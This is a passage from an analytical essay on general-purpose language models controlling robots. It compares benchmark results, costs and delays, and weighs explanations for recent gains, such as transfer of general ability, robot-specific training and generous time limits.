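*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports the opposite result when Astra was allowed to prepare more thoroughly. The tests included twelve benchmarks covering robot arms, robot hands, humanoids and navigation. Before each test, Astra studied the demonstrations that developers normally use to train policies. It wrote notes, saved useful movements and wrote small programs to adapt them to new scenes. Its neural network did not change. On four tasks with a simulated humanoid, this preparation raised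 its success rate from 70.8% to 90.8%.

The preparation helped less when the demonstrations didn't match the task. RoboDojo has no demonstrations for its open-ended instructions. These tasks were among Astra's best in the September test, but they were its worst group in the joint team's test. Astra's notes were mostly useful for the tasks they described, whereas a person who had learned to hang up a mug would probably expect to be able to hang up a coat too.

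The team also gave Astra up to ten times the usual number of movements. Its success rate on RoboDojo roughly tripled, to 81.9%, and tasks requiring precision improved the most. So in many of its earlier failures, Astra had seen that it missed and tried again, but reached the usual limit before it got the movement right.

These limits apply only to movement. RoboDojo's usual limits allow between 8 and 76 seconds of movement, depending on the task, but Astra spent an average of 55 minutes computing during each attempt. With the longer limit, attempts took more than three hours on average. The simulation paused while Astra computed, so nothing in the scene changed during that time. Even on a simpler benchmark where Astra succeeded more than 97% of the time, each attempt took nearly an hour and cost about a dollar.

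### Mistakes that nobody can undo

Extra attempts are useful only if a failed attempt leaves something to work with. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability s, ruins the task with probability r, and otherwise changes nothing. With no limit on attempts, the chance of eventually succeeding is:

s ÷ (s + r)

If s is 0.2 and r is 0.02, a robot that succeeds on one attempt in five has a 91% chance of eventually succeeding and an 83% chance of succeeding within ten attempts. If r is also 0.2, its chance of success cannot exceed 50%, however many attempts it makes.

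Astra couldn't reverse several of its failures. In one attempt, it knocked over a cup early on and spilled the liquid. It set the cup upright and went on pouring, but the attempt failed with most of its permitted movements unused. In another, a peg fell on the floor where the robot couldn't reach it. Astra also undid its own work. After putting away a laptop and hanging up a pair of headphones, it went back to adjust one earpiece and pulled the headphones off their stand.

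Some of these problems started when the model misjudged what had already happened. While hanging mugs, Astra classified one as hung because its handle overlapped a peg in the camera image. The peg wasn't through the handle, and the mug ended up on the table. A second camera angle or a gentle tug would have revealed the mistake.

A bad movement by a real robot can also damage the robot or injure someone. Zhang and colleagues began testing Astra on real robot arms but stopped because it kept making unsafe movements. Some of these damaged the equipment, but nobody was hurt. The researchers thought Astra was more reliable at understanding the tasks than at carrying them out safely.

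The joint team kept a person with an emergency stop beside each robot. Two of three attempts to insert a plug with one arm ended when a joint's collision protection shut the arm down. On another robot, finger motors stalled while gripping an object. Astra had no direct measurement of the load, only a temperature limit of 62 °C that it had set for itself, and the hand reached that limit. Both attempts to collect flowers with a third robot ended when its torso overheated.

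A model can discard a thousand failed proofs without damaging anything, but a robot may break during a thousand failed attempts to insert a plug. Automatic limits on force and temperature make the attempts safer but less likely to succeed, because Astra usually couldn't recover after a protective stop. An intelligent controller would have to learn from few mistakes, or practise where mistakes do little damage, as people do in flight simulators.

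### Eight robots and a burned egg

The joint team tested Astra on eight real robots, ranging from single arms to a humanoid. It had no demonstrations this time, only written information such as joint limits and camera positions, and it usually had an hour for each attempt. Astra controlled all eight without extra training, which is good evidence that its skill isn't tied to one body.

Astra's success depended mostly on the task. It picked up and placed rigid objects in 17 of 18 attempts but failed all 11 attempts to insert a plug. One arm folded cloth in two of four attempts, and a wheeled robot succeeded in 9 of 23 attempts at navigating and searching for things. People also had to supply some skills. With one pair of robot hands, Astra failed all three attempts to grasp an object. After someone wrote grasping movements for it to use, it succeeded in three out of three.

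Astra also worked out for itself how to put a flower into a vase when the camera on the arm holding the flower couldn't see the vase's opening. Using a robot with two arms, it moved the free arm until that arm's camera could see the opening, then inserted the flower. With only one arm, it dropped the flower beside the vase. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* points out that policies rarely learn this trick from human demonstrations, because people operating a robot usually look at the scene with their own eyes. The lack of human examples was arguably an advantage in this task.

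The humanoid could also pick things up, but a single attempt to handle an object took more than an hour. The robot spent about 90% of each run waiting for Astra to respond.

To find out what such delays would do in a home, the team built a simulated apartment where time kept passing while Astra was thinking. In one run, Astra was cooking an egg and correctly decided to turn the burner off once the egg had set. But the decision took about eight seconds, and the burner stayed on for some 90 seconds after the egg was ready, which charred it. Astra might have been able to allow for its slowness by starting earlier, but it seemed to reason as if the egg would stop cooking while it thought.

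It also lost track of things it wasn't working on. It left a refrigerator open for nearly eight minutes while carrying fruit to the table. On another occasion, it couldn't work out how an unfamiliar tap turned and kept pushing the handle until the sink overflowed. The team ran too few of these tests to say how often such failures would happen. Most benchmarks wouldn't record the open refrigerator, because they measure only the final state, and the door was closed by then.

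### Good at the piano, bad at the laundry

In November, Artificial Analysis tested newer models on the simulated humanoid that had so much trouble with dishes, a Unitree G1 with three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model had five practice attempts at each of ten tasks and could keep only the notes and programs it wrote. The model then made ten more attempts in rooms with different lighting, layouts and task details, starting each time from the same files.

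OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released on November 17, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, compared with 43 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 41 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time at four tasks: playing a melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus, fitting a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor, and walking to a goal without disturbing the packages along the way. The other models also succeeded at the walking task every time. On the remaining six tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 21 of 60 attempts. No model got any laundry into the washing machine and left it there.

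Predictable objects are probably what the successful tasks have in common. A piano key only goes down, and an abacus bead only slides along its rod. A shirt, by contrast, changes shape every time a hand touches it, so a plan that was right before the first grasp may be wrong after it. A division between mental and physical tasks doesn't fully explain the results, because the models also succeeded at the conveyor task, where attaching a part to a cart takes little thought but a fair amount of accuracy.

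If that is the explanation, Moravec's division between reasoning and movement is too simple for these models. They can control a movement if they can predict its effects, and most of their trouble comes from effects that are hard to predict from a picture. Folding laundry also requires a sense of how fabric slides and bunches, which people get largely through their hands.

The models may also have useful information that they don't apply. In another simulated benchmark, described in 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, a model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly until someone told it to hold the handles. It then lifted the pot easily with both hands. Its training data must have included plenty of text about pot handles. Similarly, in the language tests, models could rate how strongly people connect words with feelings but seldom mentioned those feelings unprompted.

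### What real robots could do by November

Simulations only approximate physical contact, so the most important results come from physical robots. In September, Astra put a red block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20, according to 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026).

Two months later, the robotics company XDOF compared Astra with its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 16 tasks with a two-armed robot, repeating each task 30 times. The average success rate rose from 19.6% to 41.2%, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). Success at picking up bread with tongs rose from 10% to 90%. The new model also tied a knot and spread out a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts. The robot had no sense of touch. The average delay before each set of movements fell from 15 seconds to 10.1, which is still far too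 long to catch anything that slips.

The data company Toloka ran a different comparison, described in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026). On a test that involved choosing the right object, Astra controlled a two-armed robot successfully in 90% of attempts, while conventional robot software succeeded in 30%. When Astra could only choose from a list of ready-made movements, it succeeded in 25% of attempts at an easier test. Simple commands seem to have made Astra perform worse here, although they had helped it in the navigation tests.

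The best language model completed about one in ten of the hardest tasks in RoboDojo-RC, a benchmark that uses real robots. Each completed task took about 30 minutes and cost $115, according to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026). These figures seem to include failed attempts, so a single attempt would take about three minutes and cost roughly $12.

| Who ran the test | Task | Success | Time or cost |
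|---|---|---|---|
| Joint research team | Moving rigid objects | 17 of 18 | Usually up to an hour allowed |
| Joint research team | Inserting a plug | 0 of 11 | Usually up to an hour allowed |
| Toloka | Choosing and handling objects | 90% | About $5 per attempt |
| XDOF | 16 two-armed tasks | 41.2% | 10.1 seconds per decision |
| RoboDojo-RC | The benchmark's hardest tasks | About 10% | 30 minutes and $115 per success |

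Each test used different robots and tasks, so the rows aren't comparable, but they do show that a single success rate for "language models controlling robots" would mean very little.

Some developers, such as Google DeepMind with its Gemini Robotics family, still build models specifically for robots, and specialised models remain ahead at some tasks. On the simulated benchmark with the cooking pot, four leading general-purpose models did better than specialised policies at following instructions and understanding space. But all four did worse than a specialised policy called Paimon at tasks such as opening doors and pouring, according to 新智元.

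There are also practical reasons to keep specialised models. Princeton doctoral student Zeyu Shen told Williams that Astra is too slow to react to sudden changes. It is also too large to run on a robot, so a robot that relied on it would need something smaller on board in case the internet connection failed. MIT's Russ Tedrake has pointed out that robotics companies working in factories collect site-specific data that general datasets lack (O'Shei, 2026, *OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains*).

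### What explains the improvement

In July, models that controlled a robot arm directly in Anthropic's kitchen tests completed at most 5.5% of tasks. By November, OpenAI was confident enough in its general models to break up its robotics team and move the researchers to other groups (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*). O'Shei describes this as a bet that robotics no longer needs its own kind of AI. Whether that is right depends on why the models improved so quickly.

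One explanation is that general ability transfers to bodies. Playground compared 21 language models and found that those with higher scores on coding benchmarks were usually better at controlling robots, with a rank correlation of 0.81. That makes sense, because the models often control robots by writing programs. Williams also notes that OpenAI had promoted Astra for its ability to build 3D models, such as a car's transmission. A language model that can work out how gears fit together should also be able to judge roughly where to put a gripper.

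However, the newest models are better with robots than their coding scores predict. GPT-6.2 Astra's rating is 382 points above the trend. On Playground's scale, a lead of that size means about nine times the odds of outscoring a rival on the same benchmark. Accounting for general intelligence scores as well only reduces the gap to 362 points.

Better coding ability doesn't seem to be driving the gains in robot ratings. GPT-6.2 Astra's robot rating is 317 points higher than its predecessor's, although its average percentile on coding benchmarks rose only from 79 to 86. Between two versions of Google's Gemini 4, the coding percentile rose more, from 64 to 84, but the robot rating rose by only 70 points.

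Playground believes developers have been training their models specifically for robots, but acknowledges that public results can't establish this. It is plausible, since *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (徐, 2026) reports that OpenAI had a robotics team until November and was hiring many more robotics staff in September. Wang Xingxing, the founder of the robot maker Unitree, has said his company did no training before a GPT model used one of its robots to find a palette, change paints and wash a brush. That rules out training by Unitree, but not by OpenAI before it released the model.

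What Astra was trained on matters for the claim that a mind must act in the world to become intelligent. If Astra learned only from text, images and code, it is strong evidence that a mind can learn a good deal about using a body without having had one. If OpenAI also trained it on simulated robots, the evidence is weaker, because Astra had a virtual body for part of its training. It would then resemble the minds in Kelly's scaffolding idea, which need a body only while they are learning. Training on recordings of other robots would be an intermediate case, since Astra would have learned from actions it didn't choose.

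There is good evidence that generous limits on time and movement raise the scores, but they don't explain why newer models beat older ones. Allowing ten times as many steps tripled Astra's success on RoboDojo, and Astra burned the egg when the simulation no longer paused for it. The pauses also favour the general-purpose models in comparisons with specialised policies, which can usually act without a long wait. However, GPT-5.5 had the same limits as Astra in the September test and failed almost every time. In XDOF's tests, success doubled while the delay got shorter.

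The explanations lead to different predictions:

| Explanation | What we should see if it is right |
|---|---|
| General ability transfers | Better reasoners do better on unfamiliar robots, whoever developed them |
| Developers trained for robotics | The newest leaders lose much of their advantage on robots unlike those in their training |
| Time limits were generous | Scores drop sharply when the world keeps moving during the model's thinking time |

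All three explanations are probably partly right. General ability seems to explain much of the difference among earlier models, robot training most likely explains the latest jump, and generous limits explain why results in simulation look so much better than results from a robot in a kitchen would. To help separate these explanations, researchers could build a robot with an unusual shape, keep its design secret until the models were finished, and test the models with and without pauses. If GPT-6.2 Astra kept most of its lead over Gemini, training on familiar robots would be a poor explanation for that lead.

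Future progress will also provide some evidence. Playground calculates that if progress continues for another year at its pace since September, the best system will finish about nine in ten of RoboDojo-RC's hardest tasks, at about three minutes and $12 each. At the average pace of the past two years, it would finish about a quarter. If the recent jump came from a first round of robot training, the slower figure may be closer, because developers can't repeat the gain from adding that training for the first time. Both forecasts assume that the models will fail less often, not that they will think faster.
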